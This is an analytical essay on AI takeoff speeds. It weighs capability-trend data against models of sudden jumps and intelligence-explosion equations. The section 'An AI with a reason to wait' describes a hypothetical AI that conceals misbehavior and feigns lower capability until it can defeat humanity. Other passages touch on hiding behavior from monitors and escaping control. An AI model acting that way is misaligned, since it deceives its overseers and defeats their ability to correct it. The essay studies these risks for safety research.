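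This explanation helps forecasters, but it is less reassuring for people affected by what AI can do. Many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, require getting every important step right, just as a phone number is useless if one digit is wrong. An AI's success rate at these tasks could therefore rise very steeply while its skill at each step improves gradually. Researchers also tend to find the smooth measure after they have seen the jump, which is the habit Yudkowsky criticized.

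Ruan's results partly answer the worry about hindsight, because several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from small models alone. Some of the earlier surprise came from comparing too few models. With only five models spread across a thousandfold or greater range of computing power, even gradual improvement can look abrupt. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks.

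Very large leaps on a single task are rare. In one of the few known cases, GPT-4 did extremely well on a test called Hindsight Neglect, which earlier models had failed. In this test, a model must judge whether a bet was worth making, regardless of how it turned out. The test came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, so it was an unusual task. GPT-4 also probably used about ten times as much computing power as its predecessor. A developer who tested models at smaller intervals might have anticipated the change.

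### The record from 2024 to 2026

Most of this research used models from before the middle of 2024. Progress since then has been much faster, so it is a better test of the claim that AI improves smoothly. But faster progress could mean that AI suddenly gains one skill, starts improving twice as quickly at every skill, or makes three years' progress at every skill in a few days. Only the last would be like a discontinuous takeoff.

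The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best available model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), according to the group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). After April 2024, the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year, about 90 percent faster than before. The speedup came at about the time companies began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

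This was a change of slope. At 15 points a year, the index should have risen by a little over 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and it rose by 17. The difference is less than three weeks of progress, too small to mean anything. A 2023 forecast that assumed the old rate of about 8 points a year would continue would have been about 13 points too low, but that error built up over several years and many models.

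Even a change in the rate of progress can be a warning sign. Grace found that 15 of the 38 historical trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. AI's acceleration in 2024 seems to have been more like the one exception, where the rate changed without a jump.

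The index can't rule out every jump that would matter. At 15 points a year, a ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts counted, would be 150 points, while the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is only 41. A two-year jump would be 30 points, nearly three-quarters of that distance. AI Impacts would not have recorded it, yet it could easily defeat safety methods that researchers had tested only on earlier systems. Century-sized jumps in shipbuilding are therefore the wrong comparison for a field that moves this quickly, and their low base rate is less reassuring than it seems.

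The record is also fairly short. The index shows no two-year jump between March 2023 and September 2026, but if such jumps happened at random about once a decade, there would still be roughly a 70 percent chance of seeing none in three and a half years.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks are in software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for cyber tasks, based on an 80 percent success rate.

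These figures also suggest that progress has sped up without a sudden jump. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic put the horizon of its February 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. That is 1.75 doublings in the six months after GPT-5, or one every three and a half months, which is between the two trend estimates. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 percent, which is only about a third of a doubling.

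After that, the measure stops being useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warns that anything above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. A true figure of 20 hours would put the model close to the trend, while 200 hours would be a jump of more than three doublings, or about a year of progress. Because the tasks are too easy, they can't distinguish between these cases. A researcher who relies on continuity needs tests that the next model will not max out, and METR's suite is no longer hard enough.

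The sharpest rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments in which players must discover the rules and goals. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and on September 3, less than six months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

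Whether this was a jump depends on which curve the scores follow. A straight line through the March and July scores predicts about 40 percent in September, which would put GPT-6 Astra roughly three months ahead. But scores bounded between 0 and 100 percent often follow an S-shaped curve, like the ones Ruan found. An S-curve through the same two points predicts a September score in the low or middle sixties, almost exactly what the model achieved. Three points are far too few to show which curve is right, but they do show that models can go from failing a test to mostly solving it within months without any unusual change in the trend.

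Epoch's index stayed close to its earlier trend through the same months, so the rise was not a jump in general ability either. The games seem to have required a skill that models lacked in March, and several companies' models acquired it within half a year. That is still a serious warning for safety work. If the skill had been the ability to hide bad behavior from a monitor, a researcher who tested for it in March would have found nothing and would have had until about July to prepare.

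GPT-6 Astra got a second score on ARC-AGI-3 that same day. Its 62.7 percent came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can see and remember. With another harness, which used memory-management features designed by the model's developer, OpenAI, it scored 99.9 percent. The model was the same, so none of the 37-point difference came from further training. The standard harness is the right one for comparing models, but the result shows that better software around a model can suddenly raise its measured ability at little cost. Someone who tracks only the computing power used in training would miss this kind of jump.

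None of these tests bears directly on Christiano's third step, that a slightly worse AI would change the world nearly as much. Kokotajlo pointed out in 2021 that if this step is right and AGI arrives in 2030, world output should double between 2025 and 2028 and again during 2029, and growth should already be speeding up. By late 2026, output was growing far more slowly than the 19 percent a year this would require. Either AGI will come later than 2030, or AI's effect on the economy will be much more sudden than the rise in its test scores. Smooth scores are therefore good evidence that weaker systems come first, but not that those systems have most of the impact.

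### After AI does the research

All of this evidence comes from a period in which people have done most AI research, though AI systems now do a growing share. In an intelligence explosion, AI would do the research that improves AI, and it is unclear how much of the evidence would still apply.

Trends over time would be the first to fail. The 15-point yearly rise in Epoch's index depends on how many researchers there are, what tools they have and how many chips they can use. If AI did ten times as much research as those people, there would be no reason to expect the index to keep rising at the same rate. METR's doubling time has the same weakness.

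Continuous takeoff only requires that ability rises smoothly with inputs, and that relationship might hold even during an intelligence explosion. The studies by Gadre and colleagues, Owen, and Ruan support it for computing power. They provide much less evidence about research effort, because they compare models that people had built with broadly similar methods. The evidence is therefore weakest for the input that an intelligence explosion would increase most.

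A threshold could also matter here, as it did for planes crossing the Atlantic. If AI can do nine-tenths of the work in a research project but people still have to do the rest, the project can go at most ten times faster, however fast the AI works. Once AI can do the last tenth too, that limit disappears. Even if every improvement in the AI were small, the final one would speed up research enormously. As with the missile, people might see this coming if they tracked which parts of the work still needed a person.

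The case for smooth progress is strongest for the next one or two generations of models, as long as companies build them in much the same way as today's. A researcher who tests a monitoring method on current systems can reasonably expect the results to be informative about those models. Assuming the same about a system designed by other AI systems would be much riskier. To find out whether progress stays smooth as AI does more of the research, AI companies would need to measure how much general ability they gain from each increase in automated research, starting while the increases are still small.

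## What models predict a sudden jump?

People who expect a sudden jump have described several ways AI development could depart from its recent pattern. To plan around one of them, a researcher needs to know what would cause the jump, what AI would look like shortly before it, and which safety methods would stop working.

### A chain reaction in research

In two essays written in November 2008, during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described four processes that can turn steady effort into very uneven progress. In a cascade, one development opens the way to the next, as when walking upright freed our ancestors' hands for tools and tools made a larger brain more useful. In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input and the process repeats. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. In recursion, an AI redesigns its own mind, so each improvement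 also makes it better at improving itself.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a cycle is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way. After ten thousand generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 if *k* is 0.999, but grow to about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001. Fermi's team built the pile layer by layer, and the layer that took *k* past 1 was much like the one below it. Yudkowsky thinks AI research could cross a similar threshold, after which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size.

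The comparison with Fermi's pile shows that a tiny change can have a huge effect, but not how soon the effect would come in AI. The pile reached a *k* of about 1.0006, and its output doubled roughly every two minutes because a generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If an AI needed a month to design and train its successor, the same *k* would give a doubling time of nearly a century. AI could explode within days only if *k* rose far above 1 almost at once or the generations were very short, and the pile is no evidence that either would happen.

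When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021, Christiano expected slow self-improvement to come before fast self-improvement. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after six months and again after another three. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason this would happen only once it was thousands of times faster. Yudkowsky answered that the slow stage might last only a month, or an hour. A feedback loop like Christiano's could still move too fast for people to respond, but that would be a fast continuous takeoff rather than a sudden jump.

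Christiano described one case in which he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely. In this case, people refuse to use AI for AI research, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and one day they change their minds. By then AI might be far better at the work than they are. A government could create this situation by banning automated AI research for five years while AI kept improving in other ways. This version of recursive self-improvement is the easiest to use for planning, because researchers can measure the gap between what AI could do in a laboratory and what it is allowed to do there.

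### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's favorite precedent for a sudden jump is human evolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. That step was also quick by evolutionary standards. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period are scaled to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees take up about one year, though the post describes this comparison as very forced.

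Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for using technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so small changes could have made them much better at all three. He compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years without hiring any salespeople, then sells millions of units as soon as it hires some. AI companies do aim for usefulness, so they should make easy improvements as soon as they can.

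Yudkowsky accepted that aiming for generality should change the curve of AI progress somewhat. But natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he inferred that a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee's brain had opened up many new skills at once. Skills that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals were enough for nuclear physics. He concluded that such designs must exist and that AI researchers might stumble on one too. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, because AI development's differences from evolution don't mean it will be smooth.

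Yudkowsky is right that such designs exist. It is much less clear that AI companies would reach one in a single step from much less capable systems, since they would have strong reasons to build and sell a crude version first. People also owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to what other people have taught them, and a person who grew up alone couldn't build a spaceship. Language models already start with a large share of humanity's writing.

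Nobody has identified the missing piece, which is the bigger problem for safety researchers. Those who accept the precedent know that a small design change might matter enormously, but they don't know which change to test.

### Steeper curves and waiting computers

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, has argued that AI capabilities could rise suddenly even if no single system makes a sudden jump, because new kinds of system can start out worse than the old ones and improve faster. Suppose the best existing method scores 50 on a test and gains a point a month, while a new one starts at 10 and gains 20 points a month. The new method catches up after about two months. After six months, it scores 130 and the old one 56. Both have improved steadily, but a researcher who tracks only the best score sees it rise from 52 to 130 in four months, a gain that would have taken the old method six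 and a half years.

Christiano agreed that a newcomer with a faster-improving method could make a huge gain, but he thought people would probably adopt the new method while it was still slightly worse than the old one.

Recent AI history contains a steeper curve of this kind. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Key innovations from that period that they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others accounted for less than another tenfold. Most of the gain came from innovations that help more as developers use more computing power, according to the team's summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The most important was the switch to the transformer,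 the design behind today's language models.

Transformers gained more from additional computing power than the design they replaced. Their advantage was small when they appeared in 2017, because training runs were still small, and it grew over several years as companies built bigger computers. More recently, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. In both cases, a new method sped up progress without an obvious jump.

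A new method could cause a sudden jump if researchers discover it after the big computers already exist. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in small training runs, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. If companies need ten years to increase their computing power 100,000-fold, the advantage grows gradually from twofold to 64-fold. If they have already built those computers, the first full-sized training run gets the 64-fold advantage at once. Yudkowsky argued similarly in the debate that once a project has a working artificial brain, it can build one a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips.

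A large stock of existing computers can also make a takeoff smoother. The first versions of a new method are usually inefficient, but a company with huge data centers can afford to run them anyway. People may then see the method in use well before anyone finds an efficient version.

A researcher can look for steeper curves and overhang in advance. If an unfamiliar design improves faster than transformers across a series of small training runs, that is a warning even if it still performs worse. But the researcher has to know the design exists, and secrecy or obscurity could prevent that.

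### A threshold in learning how to learn

Gloor suggested that an AI might need to know how to learn before the internet becomes much use to it. A simple model shows how this could produce a threshold. Suppose each article an AI understands makes *m* more articles understandable, on average. If *m* is below 1, an AI that starts with one article will eventually understand 1/(1 − *m*) articles, which is 2 if *m* is 0.5, 10 if *m* is 0.9, and 100 if *m* is 0.99. Once *m* reaches 1, only the number of articles available limits how many it can understand.

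This model resembles the nuclear pile, with articles in place of neutrons, but here there could be warning signs before the jump. As AI systems approached the threshold, each small improvement would let them learn much more from the same library. Researchers could detect this by testing a series of systems, each slightly better than the last, but they would get no warning if *m* went from 0.5 in one system to 1.1 in the next.

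A similar idea is that an AI above some threshold of "universality" could learn almost anything if it had enough time. Christiano objected in 2018 that developers would find universality so useful that they would sacrifice speed and low cost to get it early, so the first universal AI would be slow, expensive and not very clever. Yudkowsky thought this was very plausible, but he doubted that such an AI would stay weak for long. Its developers could give it a hundred times as much computing power. It might also already be able to write code and do precise arithmetic, which our ancestors couldn't do when they first became capable of general thought.

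Language models' test scores have improved smoothly, which is evidence against a threshold in the range those models have covered so far, though one could still lie above that range. Even so, Gloor's suggestion is more useful to a researcher than the comparison with chimpanzees because it identifies a quantity to measure.

### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has published the fullest recent model of a jump. He is a physicist by training who has spent the last five years studying how the brain works, according to Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes a small group that builds a new kind of AI with little warning and few resources. His argument has five steps:

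1. Language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers add to them.
2. A far more powerful way of learning must exist, because the human brain uses one.
3. Somebody will discover it, probably within 5 to 25 years, and it will need very little computing power.
4. Once it can do anything impressive that language models can't, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will make it superintelligent.
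5. This last stretch will take between zero and two years, in a world that still looks much like today's.

Byrnes says he believes the first step but doesn't argue for it in the post. His evidence for the second is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he regards as one learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that can do what the cortex does.

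For the third step, Byrnes guesses that a single gaming chip could train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing power companies used for language models in 2022. He puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a thousandth of which is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could do that many in a little over three weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this, so Byrnes doubts that governments could control such training by watching large data centers.

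The fourth step produces the jump. Language models acquire human abilities quickly because they imitate human writing. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to work more like AlphaZero, which taught itself board games from scratch. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but going further takes little more. Brain-like AI would also attract little attention or money until it could do things that language models can't. By then, Byrnes thinks, its developers would have nearly finished. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* instead has AI systems do the equivalent of millions of person-years of research over the same stage of development. Byrnes's version doesn't need recursive self-improvement, though he expects it to shorten the final stage a little.

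The signs beforehand would be easy to miss, because Byrnes expects the method to look like a minor academic specialty, good for small demonstrations and perhaps for some profitable work in robotics. He also expects language models to stall before they can do things like start a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. In 2025 he wrote that people would probably find out "quite soon" whether he was right about this. Language models haven't stalled so far, and Epoch's evidence of acceleration counts somewhat against him, but nobody has shown that they can run such a company alone.

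Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, gave the most detailed reply, in a comment on the post. He expects a weaker version of any new method to come first, perhaps combined with language models. Even if a superintelligence could eventually run on a gaming chip, he thinks someone would use a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year earlier. A method with a simple central idea can also be slow to develop, as with modern language models, which took many years of work even though their core could be explained in a 30-page guide.

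Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's computing power raised its skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured against the spread of skill among human players. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would therefore take something like 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the level of top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

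Much therefore depends on how efficient the first human-level system is. If it needs ten chips, 40,000 times as much compute is 400,000 chips, which the largest companies already have. If it fills a data center, nobody could supply 40,000 times as much quickly. Greenblatt expects early human-level systems to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and thinks closing this gap would take a while.

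The record of language models gives a rough idea of how long a brain-like method might take to mature. Byrnes's later post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes five to seven years. Byrnes doubts that the pace would carry over to a brain-like method. In a July 2026 note, he argued that it is somewhat misleading to credit language models' progress to many small improvements, and that whatever is true in that account comes from the models' reliance on data and computing power. The results from Gundlach and colleagues support him in part, since small improvements explained so little of the total gain, but they don't show that a brain-like method would mature quickly.

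Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful. If the brain's method consists of 20 such innovations, researchers might find a few of them, build a mediocre AGI, and need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that these innovations might be useful to an animal without letting an AI do anything that language models can't, in which case an AI with only some of them would still look unimpressive.

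Language models have made Byrnes's scenario somewhat more plausible in one respect, because the better they become, the further a rival method has to develop before anyone has a reason to use it. But investors often fund promising technology long before it beats existing products, and companies would search hard for a replacement if language models stalled. Byrnes has shown how a jump could happen, but it depends on his figure of 0 to 30 person-years, which is still a guess.

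### An AI with a reason to wait

Yudkowsky also described a sudden change in behavior that requires no jump in ability. Suppose an AI wants to act against its developers and can hide 95 percent of what it does. It will behave well because they would probably catch it if it didn't. Once a slight improvement in concealment makes it confident of hiding everything, it has a reason to act, and its behavior changes completely.

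*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes a hypothetical AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. The AI believes it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, so its best strategy is to spend a year pretending to be less capable than it is. To everyone else, progress seems to slow down before a sudden disaster.

In 2019, Shah hoped that people would catch clumsy deceivers first. Yudkowsky expects an early AI to understand only that its developers dislike certain actions and to avoid those actions, which would probably please the developers. If Yudkowsky is right, they could mistake the warning Shah was counting on for good behavior.

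Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on this kind of threshold than on speed in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can test their safety methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but need those methods to work afterward. They also compare AI to a nuclear reactor, which can go wrong faster than its operators can react. But their argument in the book and its online supplement doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff, since AI that improves gradually will also cross the threshold.

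Researchers can study this mechanism while still assuming continuous takeoff. One experiment would give a model a reason to misbehave, vary how likely it seems that the model is being watched, and record when its behavior changes. If the change is abrupt, good behavior under observation is weak evidence of what the model will do when it expects not to be caught.

### Is progress smooth only in hindsight?

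The 2021 debate kept returning to what to measure. Christiano asked whether they could at least compare the AI systems of 2021 with those of 2022 and talk about a rate of progress. Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

Christiano suggested several measures of progress. For almost any task, one can measure how fast the required computing power is falling or, at fixed spending, how fast the quality of the results or the revenue from them is rising. For the board game Go, one can plot the ratings of programs against spending on research. He predicted that this graph would look smooth, though he admitted that he didn't know the history of Go in much detail. AlphaGo had seemed sudden because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and he thought even that jump was equal to only a few years of progress.

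Yudkowsky thought measures of AI ability relative to spending would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. He argued that even if ability at Go rose smoothly with spending, DeepMind's sudden increase in spending still caused a sudden increase in ability. Christiano answered that nobody could surprise the world with AGI by suddenly spending more, because the industry would already have invested trillions of dollars by then. He added that he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if total investment in AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

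Yudkowsky doubted that investment would already be going to the approach that leads to AGI. The Wright brothers' plane and the first nuclear pile were unusual prototypes at the edges of much larger fields. He said Christiano's smooth view rules out anyone spending $1 billion on the path to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Byrnes's small group with a few chips would spend far less, but its success would still violate the spirit of that constraint.

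Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to turn their disagreement into a bet. Christiano suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, might climb quickly to somewhat less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. They looked for an observation that would support Yudkowsky's view well before the end of the world, but found none in that conversation.

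Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight doesn't apply to measures Christiano named beforehand, or to test scores that researchers have since predicted from smaller models. The complaint is still a strong objection to any claim that AI's effects on the world will be smooth, because nobody has a comparable record of predicting those effects. But Yudkowsky's own view has the same weakness. If it is compatible with both five years of stagnation and a leap within two, a researcher can't use it to decide what to look for next year.

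### Which models can a researcher plan by?

Byrnes's model is detailed enough to guide research plans. If future AI will learn as brains do, researchers can prepare by studying brains now. Byrnes has since written about how to design reward functions (the rules that determine what a learning system is rewarded for) and about the drives behind human social behavior. He also wants researchers to prepare ways of testing a brain-like AI in isolation before anyone can build one. Much of this work would be less useful if language models reach AGI first.

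A researcher could base an experiment on steeper curves, hardware overhang or Gloor's threshold, but would have to work out how safety methods would fail, because these models only describe how AI might advance suddenly. For example, someone could develop a monitor for language models, test it on a small system that learns differently, and see which kinds of bad behavior it misses.

The nuclear pile, the leap from chimpanzees to humans, and the possibility of an undiscovered path to AGI should raise a researcher's estimate of the chance of a jump, but they give little help in choosing what to work on.

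Shah said in 2019 that he had no model of a jump. A researcher who says the same today has to explain either what is wrong with Byrnes's model or why other people are better placed to work on it.

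## Can progress be continuous and still too fast to react to?

Even if none of the models of a jump is convincing, takeoff could still last only months. Once AI does the research that improves AI, each new system might be only moderately better than the last but arrive after a shorter wait. As *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out, Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments for a sudden takeoff can also support one that is fast and continuous. Economists' models of innovation offer a way to estimate how fast it might be.

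### The feedback equation

Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work AI can do on a given set of chips. Economists often describe progress in a technology like this:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, *R* is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1, a fixed group of researchers adds the same amount to *A* every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

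Now suppose that AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. When *A* doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

where *k* is another constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, k · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises. The ratio of the two, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

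The same ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If the ratio is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency expands the AI workforce by more than the next doubling requires, while at 0.83 the workforce expands by less than required.

For a worked example, let β be 1 and let the first doubling of efficiency take six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before:

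| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 6 months | 9.6 months | 17.3 months | 108 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |

In each case, AI becomes about a thousand times more efficient without a jump. A fairly small difference in *r* determines whether this takes nine years or less than three.

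However, *r* only measures how the pace changes after the start, and automated research could start very fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so those chips could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, and the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

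If this workforce made research ten times faster, the first doubling would take 18 days instead of six months. With an *r* of 0.83, each doubling would take longer than the last, but all ten together would take only about 11 months. Takeoff could therefore be fast even with an *r* below 1, which rules out continuing acceleration.

### Estimates of *r*

If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. For example, if effort doubled every 12 months and efficiency every 10, *r* would be 1.2.

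In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated the figure for computer chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts this to a 95 percent range of 0.53 to 1.12. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the true figure for chess is above 1.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 1.2 for computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a 2025 report by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

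Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. They averaged the central estimates for three areas of AI research, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling would take four and a half months. On these assumptions, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

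A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas these models usually assume less than a doubling because researchers partly get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep *r* the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. The pace depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, so an estimate of *r* isn't enough to predict the timing of a takeoff.

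Chan and colleagues describe several ways the estimates of *r* could be wrong. Companies increased their computing power while improving their software, so some of the apparent return to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting how many people published papers, which could bias the result either way. Finally, the estimates concern how efficiently companies train AI, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run it.

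These estimates make it quite plausible that *r* is above 1 for language models, but they are too uncertain to confirm it. Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because software can't become more efficient forever on the same chips.

### When research needs experiments

The equation assumes that AI researchers need chips only to think. But they also need chips to test their ideas, which could change the result completely.

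Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least one percent of the computing power of an AI company's largest training run. Better software reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a more advanced system on the same chips, and an informative experiment then has to be more advanced too. The company can therefore run only the same number of informative experiments each month, however many AI researchers want to run them.

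If progress depended only on those experiments, extra researchers would not speed it up. With β at 1, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the last, and ten doublings would take more than 500 years instead of 35 months. In a less extreme case, researchers and experiments might matter equally, so that four times as many researchers with the same experiments would get twice as much done. An *r* of 1.2 would then have the same effect as an *r* of 0.6, and ten doublings would take about 23 years.

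Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone would not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow with the largest training runs. But they found no clear evidence that experiments do have to grow this way. Developers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. They might also find improvements that need few experiments.

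The need for data could also slow progress. AI can test a change to computer code in minutes and learn from the result, but a biology experiment may take weeks. AI might therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it is superhuman at medicine. This offers little reassurance about the risk of AI escaping human control, since skill at software might be enough for it to escape.

### Davidson's 2023 model and its successors

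Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy goes beyond this equation to include improvements in chips, growing investment, and AI that gradually takes over tasks before it can do all of them. It treats computing power and better algorithms as interchangeable and combines them into a single quantity, "effective compute." Davidson guessed that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20 percent of them.

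The length of takeoff then depends on how quickly developers cross that gap. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year and thought it could grow a hundredfold. Crossing the gap takes almost six years at the first rate and two at the second. His median was about three years. He also expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. In his simulations, AI's contribution to research shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

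Critics of the model found a strange result in its code. If a user raises the effective compute needed for the hardest tasks to a thousand times Davidson's estimate, but keeps his estimate for the easiest 20 percent, the model has AI automate the first 6 percent of tasks about two and a half years *sooner*. This happens because the code uses the size of the gap above 20 percent to calculate the difficulty of the tasks below it. The earlier date has a large effect on the forecast because the model assumes that investment surges once AI can do 6 percent of tasks.

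The critics also objected to drawing general lessons from changing one setting at a time. A shortage of good training data might both slow the automation of the harder tasks and discourage investors, but the model treats these effects as separate.

Ryan Greenblatt raised a different problem with GATE, a later model of the same kind, in a review on the website of its developer, Epoch AI. He thought its assumptions were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance" in either speed or quality. Even the model's more extreme scenarios were much less dramatic than the takeoff he considered most likely. He said he spent only about three hours on the review and skipped some sections.

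Davidson's later work has concentrated on software. He and Daniel Eth wrote Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which keeps the number of chips fixed, as the equation above does. They estimated that *r* was between 1 and 4 by comparing how quickly AI software improves with how quickly research effort grows. They concluded that the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months. The main obstacles they saw were the chips needed for experiments and the months needed to train each new system. Davidson's 2025 report with Houlden can also represent a mixed workforce, in which AI does a growing share of the research as it becomes more efficient.

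The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives an important role in its forecasts to "research taste," or skill at choosing which ideas to pursue. An AI with better taste than any human researcher could make faster progress from the same number of experiments. The group can therefore forecast faster progress than a model that only counts researchers would, but it has to estimate how much taste can still improve.

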